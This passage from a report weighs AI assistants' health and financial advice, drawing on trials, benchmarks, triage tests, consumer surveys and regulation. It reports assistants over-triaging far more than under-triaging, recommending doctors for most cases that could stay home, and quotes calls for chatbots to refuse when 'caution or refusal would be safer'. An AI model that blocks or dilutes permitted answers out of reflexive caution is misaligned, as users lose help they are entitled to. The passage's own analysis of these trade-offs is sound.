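| Model alone, given the whole scenario, names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

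The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in judging the level of care needed. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

It is a little misleading to compare the models' 95% success rate at identifying relevant conditions with their users' rate of about a third, as most accounts of the trial do. An answer counts as correct if any condition listed is relevant, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care matters more for a patient's safety, and the models alone got that right only 56% of the time. If every participant had copied the model's choice, accuracy would have risen from about 43% to about 56%, a real improvement but much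 smaller than the gap in the first row of the table.

### Where the conversations broke down

Much of the gap arose before the model could answer well. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked.

Patients leave things out because they don't know what matters, which is why doctors interview them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients report and what doctors need to know the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases. Exam questions don't test this work, because their writers have already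 picked out the relevant facts.

The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in their final answer only about half as often. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

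Some failures clearly came from the model. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, it recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency line. Users also contributed to failures, for example by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, or by trusting an answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few users noticed a mistake and steered the model away from it.

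The participants were paid £2.25 to role-play being ill. Someone in real pain might answer a model's questions more fully, or might panic and read less carefully. The scenarios also covered common conditions, where a person's own knowledge and a web search already help a lot, so a chatbot might add more when the illness is rare.

Tests without human participants would have missed most of this. In some scenarios, models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of their users got the answer right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, choosing the right level of care 57% of the time. Their results only weakly predicted how well people chose the level of care, and did not predict how well people identified conditions. Developers still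 rely on simulated users, and OpenAI uses them to test its models on long conversations about mental health and self-harm.

### What HealthBench adds about newer models

All three models in the trial are now more than two years old, and no comparable trial with current ones seems to have appeared. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap. The quality of replies can still be compared across the years, and OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known measure of it.

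Each HealthBench item is a conversation between an assistant and a patient or clinician, and the model has to write the best possible reply to the last message. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), doctors wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, such as a fact the reply should include or jargon it should avoid, and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, checks which ones the reply meets. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that there are 48,562 criteria in all, and that OpenAI made the conversations partly by synthetic generation and partly by having people probe models for weaknesses.

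In results OpenAI published earlier, GPT-4o, the strongest model in the trial at choosing a level of care, scored 32.0 on HealthBench and 0.0 on its hardest subset. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores of 56.9 and 34.2 for the September 2026 model, a large improvement in replies.

Long answers can inflate these scores because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion, so OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. Astra's replies averaged 1,760 characters, which raises its score to 58.3. The older GPT-5.5 had a higher raw score, 58.4, but its longer replies lower it to 56.5.

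OpenAI believes that HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling", where differences between the best models no longer mean much. It recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, on which Astra scores 64.7. Switching makes sense for tracking models, but the newer test covers questions from clinicians, who already know which facts to include. Even on the original test, where a model can gain points for asking a good question, nobody then answers the question or decides whether to go to hospital.

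### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT for health questions. The same month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the service advised the right level of care. Each of the 30 scenarios had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results. Three doctors had placed every case on a scale: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

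The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. That produced 16 variants of each version and 960 replies.

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from 33 of 64 replies about just two scenarios. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, accounted for the other five. The researchers also tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies. Across all six scenarios, the under-triage rate is 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product fails in ordinary use, because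 the researchers chose which emergencies to include.

The individual errors are more informative than the error rate. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in twelve hours with only partial relief, and in one version the blood results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one of the ketoacidosis replies, it named the condition correctly but did not tell the patient to go to hospital. In *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, Ramaswamy told Digital Health that the product did well on textbook emergencies but struggled where the danger was less obvious.

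ChatGPT Health more often erred in the other direction, advising more urgent care than the case needed, which doctors call over-triage. When the patient could safely have stayed at home, 65% of replies recommended seeing a doctor, rising to 95% when the message contained no measurements. Across all the cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 119 times and under-triaged 43 times.

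A friend's remark could also change the advice. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 replies without such a remark and in 32 of 240 with one, mostly towards less urgent care. The patient's race and sex made no significant difference.

### Criticism of the test, and what OpenAI has reported since

The main criticism concerns the prompt, which required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. Real users impose none of these restrictions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how the format affected other models. With an asthma case of their own, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer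 in prose. GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct runs to 25, and two Claude models were correct in all 25 runs with either format.

The same researchers then repeated the exercise with the original cases, and the results weakened this defence of the assistants. Six newer models under-triaged 17% of the emergencies with the original prompt and 50% when they answered patient-style messages freely. All the free-text errors were advice to be seen the same day, which the graders scored as too slow because the scale has no step between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". Many of the free-text answers also told the patient to check something and go to hospital if it was bad, which is sensible in a conversation but hard to score in a single reply.

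The 52% figure is therefore fragile, but the criticism does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because it was unavailable in Australia, and the asthma patient needed the emergency department regardless of the advice's format.

OpenAI's two posts about health from the summer of 2026 both report progress on the weakness the test exposed, though neither mentions the test. The June post describes GPT-5.5 Instant, which all free users can use, as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing context. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health when it ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model. Rerunning the asthma case on the current product would quickly show how much has changed.

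A broader test of psychiatric cases, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), found fewer missed emergencies. It gave 15 models messages based on 112 cases. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. The other 763 of the 786 errors were over-triage. The models reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies, so their stated confidence would not have helped users spot the errors. The typical message was 564 words long and contained every fact needed for the decision. Few people in a psychiatric crisis write like that, and some would not recognise that they were ill, so 5.5% is probably closer to a best case than an average.

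### The man who ate bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in a medical journal, describes a 60-year-old man who read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and ate it instead of salt for three months. He then came to an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He began to hallucinate, tried to escape and spent three weeks in hospital, but he recovered.

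The patient's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, but they thought the reply was probably about replacing chloride for some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's service terms.

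The case shows that this kind of harm can happen. The doctors' own attempt makes it believable that an answer suited to a chemist or a cleaner can lead to poisoning if someone eats the substance. The case doesn't show how often this happens, how a current model would reply, or whether the man would have found bromide anyway, since he had studied nutrition and had already decided on the experiment. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says that newspapers sensationalised a much less dramatic article and that people also get bromism from medicines and supplements.

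Stories in favour of chatbots need the same caution. In 2023 the *Independent* reported that ChatGPT had found the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed. With 300 million people asking health questions every week, a one-in-a-million outcome, good or bad, would occur 300 times a week.

### Where assistants do well

A 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues provides better evidence of benefit than anecdotes do. It compared chatbot and doctor answers to 195 questions that people had posted online. Professional evaluators preferred the chatbot's answers and rated them higher for both quality and empathy, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024).

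In a more demanding comparison, OpenAI has since asked doctors to answer representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those of the doctors who had answered. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs and failed to ask for needed context less often, two of the failures that matter most in the trial and the triage test.

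Some systems can also interview patients. Google's AMIE, which Tu and colleagues built for diagnostic conversations, performed strongly against 20 primary care doctors across 159 scenarios, in text conversations with trained actors as patients. AMIE is not a general-purpose assistant, but it shows that a language model can ask useful follow-up questions.

Results in psychiatry are more mixed. In the simulated consultations of *MentalHospital* (2026), human experts outscored the best models on professional interviewing (4.25 to 3.72), but the best models scored higher on appropriate treatment (3.48 to 2.96) and expressed empathy (2.16 to 1.22). The experts were well ahead on the objective measures of clinical skill.

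Chatbots can answer health questions well on average and still give some dangerous answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors reviewed 888 replies from four chatbots of the GPT-4o generation and judged between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Those rates have probably fallen, but patients may be poor at spotting the bad replies that remain. In a small study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated answers from different models about equally well, even though doctors' ratings of accuracy and completeness did not simply match what laypeople found clear.

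The case for assistants is strongest for people who cannot see a doctor and whose alternatives are a web search, a relative's opinion or nothing. The closest available stand-in for them is the control group in the trial by Bean and colleagues, most of whom searched the web or relied on what they knew. Participants given 2024 chatbots did no better. But British adults who take part in online studies are probably good at searching, and nearly all of them can see a doctor for free. Someone who reads with difficulty, or lives a day's travel from a clinic, might gain much more, or might be less able to notice a mistake. OpenAI has studied assistants at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence* reports better outcomes for patients there. But clinicians used the assistant in that study, so it cannot show how patients would use one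 on their own.

People ask ChatGPT many health questions that don't involve deciding whether to go to hospital, such as what a lab result means or how to prepare for an appointment. One early user whom OpenAI quotes, a programme manager called Blake, used it to turn scattered records into a timeline for a physical therapist. OpenAI chose this testimonial, but the use is plausible, and it is fairly safe because a professional sees the result. Neither the trial nor the triage test measured this kind of use.

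### What a limit could fix

A developer can correct the asthma error directly, because the model had the facts and repeatedly misjudged them in the same way. The developer could add a warning for this situation ("a rescue inhaler that keeps giving only partial relief is an emergency"), and testers could check that it appears. The assistant could have ended its bromide answer by asking what the substitute was for. Neither change requires the assistant to withhold anything useful.

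Safeguards need testing too. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a crisis message when a user was thinking about suicide. In one scenario, where the user had identified a method, the message appeared in all 16 replies. When the researchers added blood results and vital signs to the same case, the message appeared in none, although the measurements gave no reason to think the person was safer.

Refusing to give triage advice would do less good than it seems, because people may fall back on their own judgement, and the control group, who had no chatbot, also underestimated how urgent their cases were. Recommending a doctor whenever there is doubt would lead to more unnecessary visits. Suppose 1,000 people write in, ten have an emergency as hard to recognise as the asthma or ketoacidosis cases, and the rest could safely stay at home. At the rates in the ChatGPT Health test, the assistant would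 miss about five of the ten and send about 640 of the others to a doctor, even without such a rule. A more cautious assistant might catch some of the five, but it would send more than 640 people to a doctor unnecessarily, and people who get the same advice every time may stop listening to it.

Rules about what the model may say cannot make up for a symptom that the user never mentioned. The developer can make the assistant ask about symptoms, which is the "question back" in the list of possible limits, but the user still has to answer. Since July 2026, ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records. This should help with old diagnoses and current medicines, but it will not reveal new symptoms, such as a headache that began suddenly an hour ago.

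The user's final choice is the hardest part for a model to influence. Participants did poorly when they had to pick from several possibilities, so a reply that opens with one clear recommendation and the reason for it would probably help more than a longer list. Allowing only general answers would make this problem worse, because it leaves even more of the choice to the person least able to make it.

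Where a developer applies a limit also matters. When ChatGPT Health was a separate space, more than 70% of health conversations among people with access to it took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. Rules confined to that space would not have covered most of these conversations.

Only a test with real people can show whether any of these changes improves decisions. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a patient-safety specialist's comment on both studies, also treats performance in real triage as the decisive test. Bean and colleagues want developers to run tests with real people before release. They paid the participants in their own trial roughly £3,000 in total, so the cost of recruiting people is no great obstacle.

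## Money: suitability, reliance and recourse

A recommendation about money is suitable if it fits the recipient's circumstances, including their age, debts, tax position and tolerance of loss. Factually correct advice can still be unsuitable. Suppose an assistant names the best savings account on the market, which pays 4%. A saver who owes £3,000 on a credit card at 25% would do better to pay off the card.

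Suitability is harder to grade than triage. Doctors could agree on the right level of care for the headache and asthma cases because each case contained the facts they needed. A tax expert can check a tax rate without knowing who asked, but judging whether "move your savings into shares" is suitable advice requires knowing whose savings they are and when that person will need them.

### What the pension question leaves out

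Suppose the 58-year-old who is thinking of giving up a final-salary pension would get £12,000 a year for life, starting now and rising with prices, and the scheme offers £264,000 in exchange. These figures are invented. The offer equals 22 years of pension. If the saver invests it, draws the same income and earns only enough to keep up with prices, the money runs out at 80. If the investments grow 2% a year faster than prices, the money lasts until about 87, but the scheme would keep paying after that.

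An assistant can easily do this arithmetic, but whether to accept the offer also depends on facts mostly missing from the question "I am 58. Should I give up mine?"

| Fact | How it could change the answer | In the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Sets how long the money may have to last | Yes |
| Health | A serious illness makes an income for life worth less | No |
| Partner | Most schemes pay a surviving partner a pension | No |
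| Other income and savings | Decide whether the saver could live through a fall in the markets | No |
| Debts | May be the real reason for wanting cash | No |
| Tax position | Decides how much of each withdrawal the saver keeps | No |
| Tolerance of loss | Someone who would sell in a panic should not hold the risk | No |
| What else the scheme offers | May meet the same need without a transfer | No |

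Two of these facts show how true statements can add up to bad advice. The first is tax. A 58-year-old can take the whole pot at once, and a quarter of it is normally tax-free. But in England, someone with no other income who took all £264,000 in one tax year would owe about £75,000 in income tax on the other three-quarters.

The other is debt. If the user mentions a £40,000 mortgage, an assistant can truthfully say that the tax-free quarter, £66,000, would clear it. But most final-salary schemes will also pay a tax-free lump sum in return for a smaller pension, so the user may be able to clear the mortgage and keep a guaranteed income. An assistant could ask about everything in the table, but no rule requires it to, and it cannot check the answers against the scheme's documents unless the user uploads them.

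The advice requirement above £30,000 is a check on this decision, because the saver cannot transfer on a chatbot's advice alone. No such check applies when someone asks a chatbot how to invest an ISA (a British tax-free savings account), or whether to empty a pension pot already invested in their own name.

### Which facts the assistants get wrong

According to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*, the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools in September 2025. One asked how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance", a deliberate mistake, since the allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, an AI search engine, corrected it.

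Meta AI caught an error that ChatGPT and Copilot missed, even though it had the lowest overall score. TechRound lists the scores as 55% for Meta AI, 64% for ChatGPT, 68% for Copilot and 71% for Perplexity, which came first. These scores covered law, health and travel as well as money.

In 2026 Which? ran a test on money alone, using the free versions of five tools. Its researchers chose 15 common questions about pensions, debt, investing, saving, insurance, equity release, tax and mortgages, and marked each answer out of 20 on five criteria. Three of the results were:

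| Tool | Accuracy | Ethical responsibility | Overall, all five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 66% | 60% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 60% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 54% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 47% | 60% |

An accuracy score of 58% is an average mark, not the share of answers that were right. An answer could lose marks for one outdated figure in an otherwise sound explanation. With 15 questions, a gap of a few points between tools means very little, and Google objected that the sample was too small to be representative. OpenAI said it got different results when it tested ChatGPT with search switched on. Both objections are fair, but the individual mistakes are still useful to know about because they fall into recognisable types.

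Some answers were out of date. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that ended in October 2024. A higher-rate taxpayer who relied on the old rate for shares, 20% instead of 24%, would set aside £400 too little on a taxable gain of £10,000. ChatGPT referred people who had lost track of a pension to an advice service that no longer exists, and it also invented a savings product. When the question did not mention the UK, several tools gave answers meant for Americans. ChatGPT and Gemini said travel insurers look back 60 to 180 days for medical conditions, but British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years.

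Other answers left out information the user needed. Several replies to a request for investment tips did not mention basic risks or the advice to hold shares for at least five years. Users are unlikely to notice a missing warning, even though they can look up a tax rate. Copilot answered a question about selling a home quickly with a sponsored link to a company that buys homes for cash, often for less than the open-market price. The link may have answered the question but been unsuitable for most people who ask it.

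The tools did best on questions with general, easy-to-find answers, such as how equity release works. They were also fairly good at asking for missing facts. When the testers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit. Gemini, which had the highest accuracy score, at first asked only for the salary.

### Sound advice for an average person

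Academic research is more favorable to assistants. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts describing their finances and seeking advice on spending and investing. They gave the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, changing the details as simulated people aged, lost jobs and saw markets rise and fall. They then calculated what would happen to someone who followed the advice for life.

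Most people would end up closer to what standard economic theory recommends than they are now. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and almost everyone held shares, mostly through diversified funds rather than single companies or crypto. The proportion of their money in the stock market fell after age 45. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results. This is good evidence that current assistants can apply the ordinary rules of personal finance, which many people don't follow.

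The advice was weaker when it needed to reflect a person's circumstances. It often used round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules. After a job loss, GPT-5.2 recommended sharp spending cuts even to simulated people with enough savings to avoid them. Part of the problem was what people had typed, because a structured prompt with full financial details produced smoother spending plans.

The model's advice also varied with details that should matter little. It recommended smaller shares of diversified stock funds in response to women's prompts than to men's. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's sex. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from the label alone. Labels for race made essentially no difference. Human advisers also treat men and women differently,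 so it is fairer to compare the model with them than with a perfectly neutral adviser. Still, if a woman mentions her sex and gets a more cautious portfolio than a man with identical finances, the advice fits a stereotype rather than her circumstances.

### The advice gap and who turns to AI

In the FCA's 2024 survey, 9% of UK consumers used traditional financial advice, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that the FCA's board commissioned. The advice gap, meaning the people who would benefit from advice but do not get it, is smaller than the other 91%, since many people with simple finances can manage without. But there are signs that the gap is large. Of people with at least £10,000 to invest, 61% keep three-quarters or more of it in cash, and about £300 billion is held in accounts that pay little interest.

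Mills commissioned an online survey about AI, which the consultancy Yonder ran with 5,026 UK adults in April 2026. In the resulting report, Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 26% said general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini provide "reliable financial information or advice". Of all respondents, 25% chose "somewhat reliable" and only 1% "completely reliable", while 36% thought the tools unreliable. The 26% figure is the survey's most quoted result and is presented as trust in AI for financial advice, but the question also covered information, so it could include someone who trusts ChatGPT only to explain what an ISA is. Among people who already used AI for money, 57% thought the tools reliable.

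The Review also states that one in five adults are already open to AI making decisions for them. This figure is the 20% of respondents who, after reading a description of an AI that moves money, switches products or invests within limits the user has set, said they would definitely or probably use it if it were available now. Only 4% chose "definitely", and 68% said they would not use it. Interest was higher in versions with less autonomy, at 30% for an AI that asks permission each time and 36% for one that only recommends.

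Estimates of how many people use AI for help with money depend heavily on the survey question. Asking AI about a confusing bill might count in one survey and not in another. Yonder/FCA found that 16% of people who manage their own finances use it for at least one task. In a Which? survey, 17% said they rely on AI for financial advice. Choukhmane and colleagues cite industry surveys in which about half of American and British adults report using it for financial guidance.

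People turn to AI most for the financial decisions that depend most on personal circumstances. Among people who had looked for a financial product in the past year, 8% of those shopping for car insurance used AI, compared with 29% for pensions, 34% for investments and 45% for debt advice, though the debt figure comes from only about a hundred people. Yet only about a quarter of those who use AI for personal finance have uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements, so most get answers based only on what they typed.

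### How far people follow the advice

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bore the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Half then saw a risky portfolio recommended by GPT-4 Turbo and half a cautious one recommended by GPT-4o, and all could change their own. The researchers had given both models the same product information in spring 2024.

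After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolio. Of those, 95% moved towards the AI's recommendation, on average about halfway. Since everyone received advice, nobody knows how many would have changed their portfolio without it. The comparison between the two halves is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to see one of two recommended portfolios. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did.

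Seeing the risky portfolio led participants to take on more risk. Their expected returns rose, but the advice did not detectably improve their Sharpe ratio, which measures extra return per unit of risk. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference to how closely people followed it.

Most worryingly, neither model had any information about the participants. A 36-year-old with no debts and a 55-year-old with a large mortgage could see the same portfolio, yet most people still moved towards the one they were shown. The models dated from 2024 and the money was imaginary, but the finding concerns people more than models, so it may well hold today.

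British consumers describe themselves as more careful. In the Yonder/FCA survey, 62% to 80% of those who had used AI to choose a product, depending on the product, said they compared its advice with other sources, while 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion. This can still fit the Korean result, because someone who moves halfway towards a recommendation after checking a comparison site may not feel that they followed it. Checking also works better for facts than for suitability. Savers can find the correct interest rate on a bank's website, but they won't learn there that they should have paid off a credit card first.

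No study seems to have followed real savers for long enough to show whether those who used an assistant ended up richer. Such a study would also need a comparison group, and most people's alternative to an assistant is no advice, since few pay for an adviser. Mills reports that debt advisers have had to correct clients who arrived with wrong information from a chatbot. A false belief can keep influencing people even after it is corrected.

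### What an adviser's client can claim

A client who gets bad advice from an authorised British firm complains to the firm first. If the firm rejects the complaint, the client can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order the firm to pay. A licensed adviser also carries professional indemnity insurance, as PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) points out, so there is usually money for compensation. If the firm has gone bust, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay instead, up to a limit. These protections cover bad advice, including advice that was unsuitable when the adviser gave it, but not an investment that simply did badly.

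Someone who acts on advice from a general-purpose chatbot cannot use either body. Suppose an adviser and a chatbot both tell the 58-year-old to draw a large sum from another pension pot, and neither has asked about tax. The adviser had a duty to ask and may have to compensate the client for the unnecessary tax. The chatbot's user has no such claim, so they bear any loss that results from leaving out facts they did not know to mention.

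Yonder/FCA asked people what they could do if something went wrong after they had used ChatGPT or Gemini for investment advice. Only 40% correctly said that neither the ombudsman nor a right to complain to the firm would help them. Among people who used AI for personal finance, the figure was 39%. This group was less likely than adults overall to say they did not know (20% against 39%) and more likely to believe in a protection that does not exist (41% against 21%).

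Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, reported that 40% of young investors mistakenly believe the FCA regulates chatbots. The likely source is the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a survey of 666 people on 24 July 2026. It found that 44% held a slightly different mistaken belief, that AI-generated financial information is regulated. The respondents were aged 18 to 40 and either owned investments or would consider buying some within a year, so not all of them were investors. In the same survey, 32% expected the ombudsman or the compensation scheme to pay if AI advice went wrong. Grice's 40% is easy to confuse with the 40% in the Mills Review, which is the share of adults who got the answer right.

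Some financial firms now offer their services through apps inside ChatGPT. Mills warns that a customer may not know whether to blame the firm, the model's developer, the platform or an agent. The Review recommends that the FCA "secure and adapt" its regulatory perimeter, but Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that the regulator will not push for new legislation.

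### From recommending to acting

Mills describes five roles that a person can play as an AI system takes on more of the work, moving from advice to action. The names refer to the human, so in the third role the customer acts as a consultant to the AI. The last column below is an inference from these descriptions.

| Human's role | Example of what the AI does | When the human can catch a mistake |
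|---|---|---|
| Operator | Summarises a product's terms | Before using the summary |
| Collaborator | Compares savings products while the user refines the search | During the comparison |
| Consultant | Builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | When answering its questions |
| Approver | Prepares an application or transfer | When asked to approve it |
| Observer | Carries out actions within agreed limits and keeps a log | After the money has moved |

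Suppose a saver tells an AI agent to keep their savings in the account with the best rate, and the agent moves their emergency fund into a one-year account that allows no withdrawals. The log records a success, because the move follows the saver's instructions, the rate is the best available, and the saver never told the agent what the money was for. If the saver had been an approver, they might have noticed the words "no withdrawals" and refused. As an observer, they may find out only when the boiler breaks and they need the money to fix it.

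Mills calls this missing information "goal data" and warns that an agent without it will competently pursue the wrong objective. People often have several financial goals and leave some unstated. An agent also needs accurate information about the customer's accounts and the products on offer, but these details are spread across many firms that describe them differently. A human adviser faces the same problems but can notice them when meeting the customer.

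Financial mistakes can also take years to show. If a customer's fund loses 10%, they cannot easily tell whether bad advice or a weak market caused the loss, and by then the agent may have made many more decisions based on the same wrong assumption. Asking for approval helps only if the customer reads what they approve. Mills notes that even professional reviewers can be overloaded or rely too readily on a model's output, and a customer who has approved twenty sensible transfers will probably not study the next one closely.

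Some customers can already delegate in this way. The American investment platforms Robinhood and Public let people connect their own agents to trade according to set criteria, and Robinhood also lets agents spend on a credit card. In one week of February 2026, agents started 120 million transactions through the Chinese payment service Alipay.

Delegation could also help the people hurt most by the advice gap. An agent can compare insurance at every renewal, which few people have the patience to do, and Mills argues that an independent agent could filter out firms' manipulative prompts. Whether these benefits justify the risk of an unnoticed mistake depends largely on whether the customer can undo it. A bad transfer between two instant-access accounts costs a few days' interest. But a customer who gives up a lifetime pension usually cannot get it back, so the approval step is worth keeping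 for that decision even if the agent's judgement is generally better than the customer's.

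## Whether to restrict: the arguments and their premises

Asking a customer to approve a pension transfer takes a minute and withholds nothing, so that kind of limit is easy to defend. A limit that keeps someone from getting an answer needs a stronger argument. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Assistants' answers are sometimes dangerously wrong.
2. Users cannot tell which answers are wrong.
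3. Users act on them.
4. The harm that follows is grave or irreversible.
5. A limit would leave people better off than the answer would.

### The case for limits

Ruani, who studies health misinformation at University College London, makes most of this argument about health in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*. Ruani complains that people treat ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as "everything chatbots", which answer even when "caution or refusal would be safer". Ruani wants independent, enforced safety standards like those for medicines and cars.

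The sponsors of New York's bill S7263 would go further, as they want professional advice to come only from licensed humans, according to *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie. TechRadar explains that licensing is meant to let people hold a trained professional to account.

Doctors' and consumers' organisations have been more cautious. *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, a statement from the American Medical Association (AMA), distinguishes AI that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the association insists on a central role for doctors. Neither position rules out a chatbot that answers patients' questions. In Britain, the consumer group Which? has warned people against relying on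 AI for financial advice, and UKTN (2025) reports the group's complaint that chatbots sound "overconfident".

Chatbots do give dangerous answers to health questions. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, cite NOHARM, a benchmark that 29 physicians developed based on 100 clinical cases. By their account, 8.9% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 24.5% of those from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick could cause severe harm. *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (BMJ Group, 2026) describes another study. One of its researchers, Nicholas Tiller, told people not to use a chatbot for any question where a reliable answer matters, according to MedicalBrief.

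Neither figure measures actual harm. A NOHARM error hurts a patient only if the patient acts on it and nobody catches it, and the other study's "half" includes both somewhat and highly problematic answers. But the premise requires only that answers are sometimes dangerous, and so many people ask about health that even a very rare error would harm some of them.

Doctors make dangerous mistakes too. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, blames fatigue, distraction and information overload for many of them, and warns against holding AI to a radically different standard. This is a good reply to the argument that errors alone justify a limit, but a weaker one to Ruani, who wants developers to test for errors and publish the results. Patients at least know that doctors have passed exams and can lose their licence.

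The second premise, that users cannot tell which answers are wrong, is partly true. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who did not know where the answers came from rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Participants were more discerning in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), in which Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people a mixture of true and deliberately false answers on subjects such as health, law and finance. On average, people rated the false answers as less accurate, but the difference was smallest among those who most disliked uncertainty.

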